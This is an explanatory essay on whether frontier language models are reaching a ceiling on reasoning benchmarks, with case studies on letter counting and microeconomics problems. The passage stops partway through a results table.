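# Are Language Models Reaching a Ceiling on Reasoning Tasks? Telling Saturation, Diminishing Returns and Slow Improvement Apart

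## What does it mean to say that AI progress has reached a plateau?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people use them to answer questions, write code and solve mathematical problems. A frontier model is one of the most capable language models available at a given date, so the models that count as frontier change over time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023 but is far from being one now.

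People who say that AI progress has reached a plateau mean that newer frontier models are hardly better than older ones. Researchers usually compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies also use benchmarks to decide whether to deploy a model, and governments use them when writing rules. Misreading a benchmark can therefore lead to bad decisions about deployment or regulation.

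### How a score comes about

To build a benchmark, researchers write or collect the tasks and, where the tasks have right answers, an answer key. An evaluator then gives the model every task in the same wording. If the questions are multiple choice, a program compares the model's answers with the key. If the task is to write code, the evaluator runs the code against a set of tests. A human or a second model grades essays. The score is usually the share of tasks the model got right, so a model with 188 correct answers out of 200 scores 94%.

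Small choices, such as the exact wording, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use, can change that number. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, describes cases in which independent testers got lower scores than the developers had reported. Consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that invited comments until March 2026.

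Even a careful score is an estimate. The 200 questions are a sample of those that could have been asked, and a model may answer the same question differently on a second try. Two models that score 94% and 95% differ by only two answers, which may be due to chance. In another publication, NIST analysed the results of 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks, using a statistical method that can account for both kinds of variation. The method separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from "generalized accuracy". A summary of the work by Future Ethics lists confusion between the two among the faults that NIST found in current evaluations.

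Every percentage score also has a ceiling, the highest score that the test allows. The ceiling is at most 100%, and errors in the answer key can lower it. If 6 of the 200 answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 97%. Headroom is the gap between a model's current score and the ceiling. In this example, the model at 94% has three points of headroom, although the chart seems to show six.

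A benchmark's ceiling can be higher than human performance. The AI Index rescales many results so that 100% is the human baseline, and on that scale a model can score 105%. Models that have passed the human level may still differ measurably from one another, in which case the benchmark is still useful for comparing them.

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and can no longer be told apart statistically. Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index based on measurement error, and they rated 29 of the 60 language benchmarks they examined as highly or very highly saturated. The index measures how tightly the top five scores cluster, but not how close they are to the ceiling. Some of the 29 may therefore be tests on which the best models have similar scores well below the ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

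### Four situations that look alike on a chart

The best score on a benchmark may level off over time for several reasons. The simplest is a **finished task**, one that models already do as well as anyone could. An adult who can recite the alphabet will not get better at reciting it, but can still learn other things. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation for this reason as real progress when the test is valid.

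A **worn-out test** is one that has become too easy to measure continuing gains in ability. A strong student may score 98 out of 100 on an easy arithmetic exam at fifteen and again at eighteen. Her score doesn't reflect the calculus she learned in between, because the exam covers only arithmetic.

Something like this happened in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and several publications asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argued that it was not. Its writer asked Alex Wilkins, who had written a *New Scientist* article on the supposed slowdown, which benchmarks he had in mind. He named MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The MMLU score had risen from 44% with GPT-3 to 86% with GPT-4, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%. Neither score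 could have risen by as much again after GPT-4, because at most 14 points remained on MMLU and 33 on HumanEval.

Scores had much more room to rise on SWE-bench Verified, a harder test built from real programming problems. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8% of the problems, and GPT-5 solved 65%. How much of that gain reflects general skill is open to dispute, since Akhtar and colleagues cite a finding by OpenAI that scores on this test increasingly reflect exposure to the same software projects during training. But even if the real gain is smaller, scores on MMLU and HumanEval still don't support the argument for a plateau, because those tests could not have shown a large gain whatever the models had learned.

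**Slow improvement** is a small gain per unit of time, regardless of how much input produced it. A pianist who practises for ten minutes a week gets only a little better each year, though each minute of practice may be as useful as anyone else's.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes forecasts of how fast AI is improving. He measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, in this case 80%. Naam compared the horizons that OpenAI and Google had found in their own internal work with estimates derived from benchmark scores. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap doesn't show that progress is slow, because a model can be far below a forecast and still be improving fast. His other comparison bears more directly on speed. OpenAI's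 internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts had predicted, but it did grow, and a few months is a short period from which to judge a trend. Naam himself calls the capabilities impressive, and he does not claim that progress has reached a plateau.

**Diminishing returns** set in when each added unit of input, such as computing power, yields a smaller gain than the one before. A new runner's first month of training may take five minutes off her ten-kilometre time, and a second month of the same training only one. She might keep improving at the earlier rate for a while by training much harder. The pace of progress is the gain per unit of input multiplied by the rate at which input is added, so progress can continue for years without slowing if someone pays for enough extra input to offset the shrinking gains.

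Readers can easily mistake a claim about the inputs to AI development for a claim about its pace. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a Stanford project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Its third report came out in November 2026, and *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve main conclusions. One is that scaling, or building models with ever more data and computing power, "is running into data and compute constraints". Another is that AI developed at an unprecedented pace over the past five years, and that the next five should surprise people just as much if the pace holds. These conclusions are compatible because the first is about inputs, not pace.

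Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, covered the same study, describing a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of computing power. The article adds that the panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Its headline about scaling "running out of road" could still lead a hurried reader to think that progress had halted generally. A shortage of data is also different from diminishing returns, because good training text could run out while each additional page would still have helped as much as the last.

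These distinctions matter for forecasting. When models have mastered a task, or a test no longer measures progress, we can infer little about other tasks. A model's perfect score in arithmetic, for example, doesn't help predict how well next year's model will review a contract. Slow improvement affects when new capabilities arrive, and therefore how long a school or an employer has to prepare. Diminishing returns affect how much the next gain costs and whether companies will keep paying for it. These situations can also occur together. A benchmark may stop measuring progress in the same year that training becomes more expensive, in which case its flat scores are not evidence about training costs.

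A sensible first check is how far the best score is below the test's ceiling. If the best score has stood at 96% under a ceiling of 97%, there is little room to measure further gains, and the flat line is compatible with any of the four situations. If it has stood at 40% for two years, the ceiling is not the cause, and either the models have stopped improving on that kind of task or something is wrong with the test.

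### One task and general capability

A plateau on one task and a plateau in general capability are different claims, and evidence for one may not support the other. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), published in April, opens its list of findings with the claim that "AI capability is not plateauing". In support it cites results on several hard tests, including a rise on SWE-bench Verified from 60% of the human baseline to nearly 100% within a year. It also cites the 88% of organisations that use AI, but that figure measures adoption and is not evidence of capability.

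The same index shows how uneven ability can be. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Yet the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people. Someone who tracked only Olympiad problems in 2025 would have had a very different idea of AI's progress from someone who tracked only clocks. Average ability can rise while performance on some tasks stays flat, and as it rises, one would expect more tasks to have no room left for improvement. A convincing case for a general plateau would need evidence that frontier models have stopped improving on many different tasks that still have headroom.

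People also mistake close competition between companies for a plateau. The Arena leaderboard asks people to vote between two models' answers and turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. In March 2026, the leading models of four companies were within 25 points of one another. By the standard chess formula, the 22 points between Anthropic in first place and OpenAI in fourth mean that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time. But all four companies had improved as they drew level, and the top rating had risen from 1,322 in early 2023 to 1,503.

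One way to measure progress without questions or an answer key is pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that this measure has tracked progress remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. However, it misses gains from later stages of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model tries out answers and developers reward the successful ones.

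### Three test cases

Letter counting, microeconomics and economic history make useful test cases because they differ in how firmly anyone can say what a right answer is.

A test of counting letters, such as the r's in "strawberry", has a ceiling of exactly 100%, because a one-line program can produce the answer key without error. The tester can also make up an unlimited number of new words, which rules out memorised answers. If models succeed across long and unfamiliar words, there is no room left to improve, and if they fail, the cause isn't an error in the key. But the task is trivial, so success at it is weak evidence about any work that people would pay for.

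Microeconomics, the study of how households and firms respond to prices, is a technical subject with standard textbooks and exams. An examiner may ask who bears most of a cigarette tax when smokers hardly cut back as the price rises. The answer is the smokers, and the reasoning is standard. A benchmark can work as intended here, although its answer key may contain mistakes and the same questions may have appeared in a model's training text. The subject also extends well beyond the introductory course, so if scores on a textbook test go flat, researchers can set harder problems from the same field to find out whether models have mastered the subject or the test has just become too easy for them.

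Questions in economic history have no such answer key. Scholars have argued for generations about why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, and a good answer weighs their explanations without reaching a result that a program could check. Someone has to judge the essays, so any score depends on the judge's knowledge and taste as well as on the model. We also don't know where the ceiling is, which makes it hard to test claims like the economist Tyler Cowen's, that answers to ordinary questions have little room left to improve. When readers rate a new model's essay no higher than the old one's, the essays may be equally good, or the readers may be unable to tell which is better.

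## Can language models now count the letters in a word?

The best language models can now count the letters in ordinary words if they first write out the spelling or run a short program. They are less reliable when they have to answer immediately, when someone has altered the spelling, or when the string is very long. In 2024, many leading models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" as two instead of three. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, recalls that most models of that generation got letter counts wrong about half the time.

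### Why the question was hard

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens rather than letters. Tokens are strings of characters that often occur together. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) describes them as a compromise between whole words and single letters. With whole words, a model would have to choose from a huge vocabulary at every step, and with single letters it would need far more steps to finish a sentence.

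Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, show how GPT-4's tokeniser splits "strawberry". To answer the question directly, GPT-4 had to get through these steps:

1. The tokeniser cut the word into "str", "aw" and "berry".
2. It replaced each piece with that token's number in a fixed vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.
3. The model looked up an embedding for each token, which is a long list of numbers learned in training. The embedding may reflect the token's spelling, but it doesn't list the letters.
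4. The model had to recall that "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two, add these up, and give the total as the next thing it wrote.

GPT-4o's tokeniser cuts the same word into "st", "raw" and "berry". The split also changes with capitals, spaces and punctuation. Rabe and colleagues list sixteen ways of writing the word that differ in these details, and GPT-4's tokeniser uses 22 different tokens for them. A model therefore has to learn the spelling of the same word many times.

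Models learn much about spelling this way. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers to read facts about a word from the internal numbers of 16 small and medium-sized open models. In every model, the classifiers could recover the first letter, the last letter and the most frequent letter better than was possible from cues such as the word's length. About 70% of this information was already in the embeddings. When a model had a question to answer, later stages of processing added more information about the letters, and larger models added more than smaller ones. The smallest models had less information at the point where they had to answer than at the word itself, so part of their difficulty was in using what they had stored.

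### What tests of immediate answers found

Fu and colleagues gave eight models 10,000 randomly chosen words and asked how many times each letter appeared in each word. The instructions included "strawberry", with its three r's, as a worked example. The models had to answer without any working, and a single wrong count meant failing the word. GPT-4o did best but still failed on 17% of the words, and most of the models failed on more than half.

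Uzan and Pinter (2025) set an easier task in *CharBench*, counting how often one particular letter appears. They drew 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from ordinary text and told seven models to answer with the final number only. The models were right 77% of the time on average, and GPT-4o was right 89% of the time. Finding a letter's position was harder, with average accuracy of 44% for its first appearance and 32% for its last.

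Both teams also looked at which words caused errors. The table shows how strongly several properties of a word correlated with GPT-4o's mistakes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Property of the word | Fu and colleagues | Uzan and Pinter |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Word length | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Number of tokens | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| How common its tokens are | −0.09 | not tested |
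| How common the word is | −0.05 | not tested |

Repeated letters predicted errors best in both studies. Fu and colleagues measured repetition as the total number of letters in a word minus the number of distinct letters, while Uzan and Pinter used the correct count of the letter in question. Length mattered more in the earlier study, perhaps because the models had to count every letter rather than just one. Rare words were hardly more difficult than common ones, so the errors did not come from the models having seen some words too seldom.

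The models could usually tell which letters a word contained. Fu and colleagues found that they seldom reported a letter that was absent, but tended to undercount letters that appeared two or three times. One possible reason is that most letters in a word appear only once, so "1" is a good guess. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, saw an extreme form of this in small open models. Versions of Gemma and Qwen answered nearly every question with the same count, typically 1, and their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing.

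### How much of the problem was tokenisation?

Researchers disagree about how much tokenisation contributes to letter-counting errors. Fu and colleagues found similar error rates for words in which a letter appears twice within one token and words in which it appears once in each of two tokens. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, inserted, deleted and shuffled characters so that the tokeniser would expose more of the spelling, but none of these changes helped every model they studied. These results suggest that counting itself was difficult for the models, however the words were split into tokens.

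These results don't rule out tokenisation as a cause, though. The number of tokens in a word is a poor measure of how much of its spelling is hidden from the model, because even a single token hides all the letters in it. Changing the model's input gives better evidence. Rabe and colleagues trained two small models on the same data in the same order, but added each token's spelling to the embeddings of one of them. That model counted letters correctly 27.4% of the time, more than twice the other's 12.6%, but still got nearly three-quarters of the questions wrong.

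Models can also read text byte by byte instead of in tokens, which for English means roughly letter by letter. In *Byte Language Models* (2026), such models spelled words correctly at least 99.8% of the time, while token-based models managed between 52% and 82%. The gap was even wider when the task was to swap letters, where no token-based model scored above 18%. These spelling and editing tests show that tokens make it harder for models to access letters, but they don't measure how well either kind of model counts.

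*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) compared English words with random strings of the same length. The random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a clear difference. Tokenisers cut them into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token instead of 3.2, so more of the spelling is visible. The counting task in this benchmark was to give the length of a string, not the number of times a letter appears. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% on English words of one token to 46.2% on those of six or more. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so the number of tokens explains only part of that fall.

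### What changed

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. To answer the strawberry question, it can first write "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", which puts each letter in its own token. It can then go through the list and count one r at the third letter, two by the eighth and three by the ninth. This lets the model recall the spelling, count the r's and answer in separate steps instead of all at once.

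A model with access to tools can avoid counting. It writes a line of code such as `"strawberry".count("r")`, a computer runs it, and the model reports the result. The code gives the right number for a word of any length, as long as the model copies the word correctly. Uzan and Pinter mention both remedies, but they ruled them out by instructing models to give only the final number. Their scores therefore measure how well models count without writing out steps or running code.

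The most direct evidence on frontier models from 2026 comes from a study of online shopping, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026). It used letter counting to check that a model's reasoning setting made a real difference. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered five questions, with 500 calls per model at each setting. Both Claude models scored 100% even with reasoning switched off, because they spelled the word out in their replies anyway. Reasoning helped most where a model didn't already do this, so accuracy seems to depend on whether the model writes out the letters, whatever its reasoning setting. Five questions are too few to show how these models handle unusual words.

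Extra reasoning doesn't always help, at least in smaller models. In Larni and colleagues' tests of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, it raised accuracy on the words with the most tokens from 46% to 75%. But it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score from 95.2% to 88.6% on a test of whether a string reads the same backwards. Gemma4-31B scored about the same with or without reasoning on the four tasks it had nearly mastered.

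### Ordinary words, altered spellings and long strings

Frontier models can also edit words letter by letter. In *PACUTE*, Montalan, Africa and colleagues (2026) asked models to insert, delete, replace and swap letters in Filipino words, and let them reason before answering. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on 800 such tasks. Its score dropped to 77.5% when it had to take words apart into roots and affixes and build new ones, and to 83% on questions about syllables and stress, where native speakers scored about 97%. Because it made no mistakes editing letters, its lower scores reflect gaps in its knowledge of how Filipino words are built.

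Altered spellings caused more errors, especially in earlier models. In *How many rs in strawberrry*, a user of Google's developer forum asked several Gemini 2.0 models to count the r's in a misspelling that has four. They answered three, and one silently corrected the spelling in its reply. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues still got wrong answers from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini with misspelled and made-up words.

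The official ChatGPT account announced on April 28, 2026 that the chatbot could finally count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar (2026) reported that users soon found it miscounted the r's in "cranberry". In June, Yank-Jacobs noted that the AI summaries in Google's search results kept stating that the word "Google" contains p's. These reports show that the errors still happened in widely used products, but not how often, because people mostly share the wrong answers. A consumer product may also use a fast model that answers without reasoning.

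Language models are less reliable at counting in long strings. In Language Log's *AI counting again*, a version of Gemini 2.0 got "strawberry" right but miscounted the 50 e's in the first sentence of the US Declaration of Independence. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, have since measured the limit systematically. They gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were, without tools. For each model, they estimated the length up to which it gave the exact number more than half the time.

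The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 only 89. Models were nearly always right below their limit and nearly always failed just above it. The limit also depended on the format. One frontier model counted to 89 when the letters were separated by commas, but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§).

Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off. With it on, the typical model wrote 224 times as much text, but the median change in the limit was zero. They suggest that a row of identical items has no landmarks. A note such as "forty so far" doesn't show which "a" the model had reached. Copying the row doesn't solve the problem either, since the two models they tested on this began to make mistakes after a few hundred items. Ordinary words are short and mostly made up of different letters, so a model can write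 them out and keep its place.

Counting one letter in a long random string falls somewhere between these cases. Dai and Fan ran a similar test in which six open models had to count a target item scattered among other items and answer immediately. Between 10% and 48% of the answers were exactly right, even though the same models could count well past these totals in a uniform row.

### Is the task finished, or did models memorise the answer?

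The evidence suggests that models can already count the letters in short, correctly spelled words if they spell the words out or run code, so even a much more capable model would show no progress on that task. Tests have still left room for improvement when models answer directly, when the spelling is odd, or when the string is long.

Developers may instead have trained their models on the famous "strawberry" question without fixing the underlying weakness. "Cranberry" is a good check, since it also has three r's and ends in "berry". A chatbot that counted the letters should do equally well on both words, so the "cranberry" failures that TechRadar reported suggest that ChatGPT had learned something specific to "strawberry". Rabe and colleagues also saw signs that models had been trained on the question.

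But memorisation can't fully explain the results. Montalan and colleagues used a program to generate their tasks from Filipino word lists, and a model could hardly have memorised 800 answers of that kind. Both readings can be true if the best models have a reliable method for ordinary words but some products answer without using it. Besides using new words, a tester should therefore record whether the model wrote out the letters or ran code.

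### What the earlier scores failed to predict

Letter-counting scores rose little between 2023 and the end of 2024. On Uzan and Pinter's test, GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was right 79% of the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model released in mid-2024, scored 81%, and DeepSeek-V3, from the end of that year, scored only 75%. GPT-4o did better, at 89%, but no model was close to 100%. From these scores, one could easily have concluded that language models were approaching a limit below 100%.

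Those scores came from models that had to answer in one step. Once models began to write out the letters, the main obstacle disappeared for ordinary words, even though their text still passed through a tokeniser. The size of the jump is uncertain because the studies used different words and models. But Halimeh and colleagues compared the same models with reasoning on and off, and those that didn't already spell out words gained most from it. The flat stretch showed that larger models alone were not solving the problem quickly, but not whether someone would find another way to solve it.

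The same caution applies to the flat line that Dai and Fan found. The median limit on counting identical items rose only 1.6-fold over the models' release years, while the amount of text a typical model can take in grew about 80-fold. Writing out intermediate steps removed the limit for ordinary words but has not done so for identical items, and the researchers found no wording of the question that raised it. They suggest that models with an external memory might count further. A one-line program can already count a row of any length.

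## How close to the ceiling are models in microeconomics?

Frontier models are probably close to the ceiling on short textbook problems in microeconomics, although there seems to be no broad test of the newest models. Studies from 2026 found more room for improvement on graduate exam problems and on judging how an economic effect depends on its setting.

In microeconomics, the solver has to work out which procedure to use, whereas a letter-counting question always calls for the same one. A typical problem describes people or firms pursuing a goal, such as the highest profit, within limits such as a budget. The solver has to turn this description into equations and decide which case applies, for instance whether a buyer will spend everything on one good or split the money between two. A solver who picks the wrong case will get the wrong answer even if the arithmetic is correct.

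### A trap in supply and demand

Suppose the price of oil rises and the market stays in equilibrium, which means that buyers want exactly as much oil as producers offer. What happens to the amounts consumed and produced? They must change by the same amount, because they stay equal. The tempting answer, that people consume less because oil costs more and companies produce more because it sells for more, therefore can't be right.

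Say that at a price of P dollars a barrel, buyers want 120 − P million barrels a day and producers offer P − 20 million. These amounts are equal at a price of $70, when 50 million barrels change hands. Either of two events could then raise the price:

- Buyers want 20 million more barrels at every price, perhaps because of a cold winter. Setting 140 − P equal to P − 20 gives a price of $80 and a quantity of 60 million barrels.
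- Producers offer 20 million fewer barrels at every price, perhaps because of a war. Setting 120 − P equal to P − 40 also gives a price of $80, but a quantity of only 40 million barrels.

The right answer is therefore "it depends on what moved the price". Economists call the mistake of drawing conclusions without knowing the cause "reasoning from a price change". At $80, the original equations give demand of 40 million barrels and supply of 60 million, so the market is no longer in equilibrium.

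In December 2024, the economist Scott Sumner put this question to GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, because he couldn't find o1, the new OpenAI reasoning model that Tyler Cowen had challenged people to stump. Sumner wrote on Econlib, an economics website, that GPT-4o mini fell into the trap and kept making the same mistake after several hints. His readers then tried other models, and three of them posted or reported correct answers from o1, which took 16 seconds in one case. The smaller o1-mini gave the wrong answer after a couple of seconds.

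Another reader asked GPT-4o the question four times, adding a request to avoid the fallacy. Three answers were perfect and the other was good, so the model could apply the relevant economics but needed a reminder to do so. We can't judge o1's reliability from blog readers' attempts, but they show that headroom can disappear quickly, since the models that failed and the one that succeeded were available in the same week.

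Sumner added an update about o1's success but still denied that it was a good economist. He called its essay on why inflation is hard to predict "mostly a mix of empty clichés and irrelevant comments". He complained, among other things, that it ignored the interest that central banks pay on bank reserves. His verdict is harder to check than an answer about oil because an essay has no answer key.

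### Textbook problems

One trick question covers very little of the subject. *STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) divides economic decision-making into 64 skills, most of which concern decisions under uncertainty or game theory, the study of situations in which each player has to anticipate the others. The paper tests 14 models on these skills and summarises the results in a "rationality report card".

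*STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to markets in which nobody is big enough to influence the price. A small farm deciding between wheat and corn, for example, can take the price of each as given. The benchmark has 58 elements in four areas, plus a few more for basic mathematics.

| Area | Elements | What the solver has to do | Results in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
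| Consumers | 22 | Choose what to buy, how many hours to work and how much to save | Leading models did well on simple properties of demand, but much worse on saving over time |
| Producers | 16 | Work out costs, how many workers to hire and when to invest or leave a market | Most models were close to guessing when they had to maximise profit |
| Whole markets | 10 | Add up supply and demand, find the equilibrium price and predict how it will change | Accuracy was higher, largely because the questions supplied the equations |
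| Welfare and policy | 10 | Measure the gains from trade and the effects of taxes and monopolies | Only o1-preview consistently calculated the loss caused by a monopoly |

The researchers first wrote question templates by hand, with blanks for the numbers. In one template, Sophie is buying university textbooks, and the solver has to calculate her consumer surplus, the difference between what she would have been willing to pay and what she pays. GPT-4o then rewrote each template for up to ten domains: consumer goods, medicine, finance, education, technology, entertainment, environmental policy, politics, sports and gambling. In the sports version of the textbook question, John is buying hockey sticks.

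GPT-4o also rewrote the questions from five perspectives, to be about "I", "you", an unnamed person, a woman or a man. Each element can have up to three question types. In a problem about a firm, for example, the model might have to find the highest possible profit or the amount of labour needed to reach it.

The researchers checked the rewritten templates by hand and corrected them where necessary. GPT-4o then varied the wording and the objects, bringing the total to 30,000 templates. The researchers spot-checked 500 templates for each element and judged 99.88% of them valid. Finally, a program filled in the blanks with random but sensible numbers and calculated the answers. Because anyone can generate new questions this way, a model gains little from memorising the old ones.

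Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on a total of 21,000 multiple-choice questions. Most were open models, some of them small, but they also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Because testing was expensive, o1-preview answered questions on only 13 elements, compared with 35 for the other closed models. It came first on all 13 and was highly accurate even on the profit problems that the other models failed. None of the other models was consistently best.

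Many of the errors came from solving a similar problem instead of the one posed. One task was to find the cheapest way for a buyer to reach a given level of satisfaction. In about half of their wrong answers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the more familiar problem of finding the most satisfying purchase for a given budget. Raman and colleagues call these "near-miss" solutions and worry that users who can't check the answer will accept them.

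Some correct answers were also weaker evidence of reasoning than they seemed, because the models found them by testing the options. When asked how much a firm should invest or how many workers it should hire, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet put each of the four options into the profit formula and picked the best. Every correct answer in a spot check was reached this way. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on these problems when it could see the options while reasoning, and 27.1% when it saw them only afterwards, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. When models had to answer without any options, none got more than 10% right, although o1-preview was not in that test.

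Seeing the answer options could even correct a model's reasoning. In one question, 820 city shoppers would each buy about 5.4 items of bedding, and 384 suburban shoppers would each buy about 2.5. When GPT-4o saw the options, it multiplied each amount by the number of shoppers and got the right total of about 5,412. Without the options, it added the two amounts per shopper and answered 7.9.

Other mistakes were more basic. The loss from a monopoly is the area of a triangle, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the same wrong formula in nearly 44% of its answers. Accuracy sometimes also depended on the story around a question. On theorems about when markets are efficient, the same model was 66 percentage points more accurate on questions about consumer goods than on questions about technology. In the technology questions, models often didn't recognise the standard economics problem.

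These scores are dated, since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the errors described here come mainly from models without built-in reasoning. When Raman and colleagues presented the benchmark at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025, they still reported on 27 models, and a search found no newer runs. The o1-preview results suggest that reasoning models removed much of the room for improvement, but 13 elements are too few to show that no difficult ones remain. Even o1-preview's accuracy fell by 15.1% when the researchers replaced the correct option with "No other option is correct".

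### Graduate exam problems

More recently, Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 language models on 60 harder, graduate-level problems based on qualifying exams, which doctoral students take before starting their research. The topics include monopoly, bargaining, price controls and the choice between work and leisure. A typical problem is 226 words long and takes several steps to solve. Each has a single verified answer, and Akimitsu keeps the problems private to keep them out of training data.

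Every problem came in two versions, one of which contained a red herring, a passage typically 37 words long that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Akimitsu presented each version with and without a request for a full explanation. Because every problem appeared in all four forms, any difference in accuracy between the forms had to come from the red herring or the request, not from the difficulty of the problem. Each model answered each form five times, which produced 45,402 usable responses.

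Grok 4.3 graded most of the responses using the verified answer and a worked solution, and a fixed rule graded some of the short ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded a sample, and its grades matched Grok's on 97.6% of the answers.

On the problems without a red herring, the models averaged 58.7% accuracy, with scores ranging from 27.4% to 83.4%. Models that reason by default did better than the others, but the red herring lowered accuracy by about the same amount in all three groups.

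| Type of model | Models | Without red herring | With red herring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% |

The best score is nearly 17 points below 100%, but the real headroom may be smaller. Models almost always solved the easiest problem and got the hardest right only 0.3% of the time. The hardest problem may be extremely difficult, or its answer key may contain an error. Akimitsu also ran every model in its default mode, so GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered without their separate reasoning stage. Across the 38 models, those that wrote more before answering tended to be more accurate, so some of the gap may reflect the default settings rather than the limits of the models' ability. The scores are also slightly out of date, since none of the models dates from the autumn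 of 2026.

The red herring lowered accuracy by about 12 points overall, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. On average, strong models lost as much as weak ones, so getting better at the problems had apparently not made models better at ignoring irrelevant information. Scores on problems without red herrings would not reveal this weakness. But students also lose marks because of distracting details, and without a human comparison we can't say whether the models are unusually easy to mislead.

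To measure confidence, Akimitsu asked each model in a separate conversation to rate the difficulty of a problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The ratings predicted errors poorly, except that models were much less accurate on the problems they rated hardest. Models were right 66.6% of the time on the quarter of problems they rated easiest, 67.7% on the second quarter, 59.4% on the third and 38.1% on the hardest.

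The red herring lowered scores more on problems that were easy for a model, by 17.6 points in the easiest quarter and 6.1 in the hardest. Part of this difference arises because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse with the red herring added. The pattern weakened when Akimitsu left out the problems that a model had rarely solved.

Models also rated problems as slightly easier when they contained the red herring, which is the finding the paper's title refers to. The difference was only 0.18 points on the ten-point scale, and the statistical evidence for it is weak. There is stronger evidence that wrong answers look much like right ones. When Akimitsu requested an explanation, the red herring reduced accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1%, but the share of responses in which the answer followed from the stated reasoning fell only from 85.9% to 84.6%. A reader who checks only whether the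 answer follows from the reasoning would therefore miss most of the additional errors.

### Effects that change with their setting

In both of these tests, the problem contains everything needed to find the answer. But economists who advise governments usually have to predict what a policy will do in a particular place. A higher minimum wage may reduce employment where many firms compete for workers, but increase it in a town where one employer dominates and has kept wages low by hiring few people.

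Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, tested whether models can take such differences into account. They point out that earlier benchmarks, such as Guo and Yang's EconNLI (2024), which tests inferences between pairs of economic events, usually leave out the setting. Lee and colleagues used language models to extract 10,490 findings from 2,595 studies in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding consists of a cause, an outcome, a description of the setting and the effect, which is positive, negative, mixed or not statistically significant. Economists checked a sample of the findings that had passed automatic filters and approved 86.6% of them.

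The models had three tasks. In the simplest, they read about one setting and predicted the study's result. In the second, they also saw the result of a related study from another setting. For example, one pair consists of an experiment with insurance subsidies in Jiangxi, China, and an American programme of subsidised insurance. The effect differed between the two settings in 124 of the 415 pairs, so a model that copied the result it was shown would get those wrong. In the third task, the researchers deliberately misreported the related study's result without telling the models.

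Lee and colleagues updated the benchmark in October 2026 with results for 19 models. The table shows the accuracy of five of them.

| Model | One setting (economics) | Effect differs between settings | Earlier result misreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 33.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.4% | 66.1% | 74.2% |
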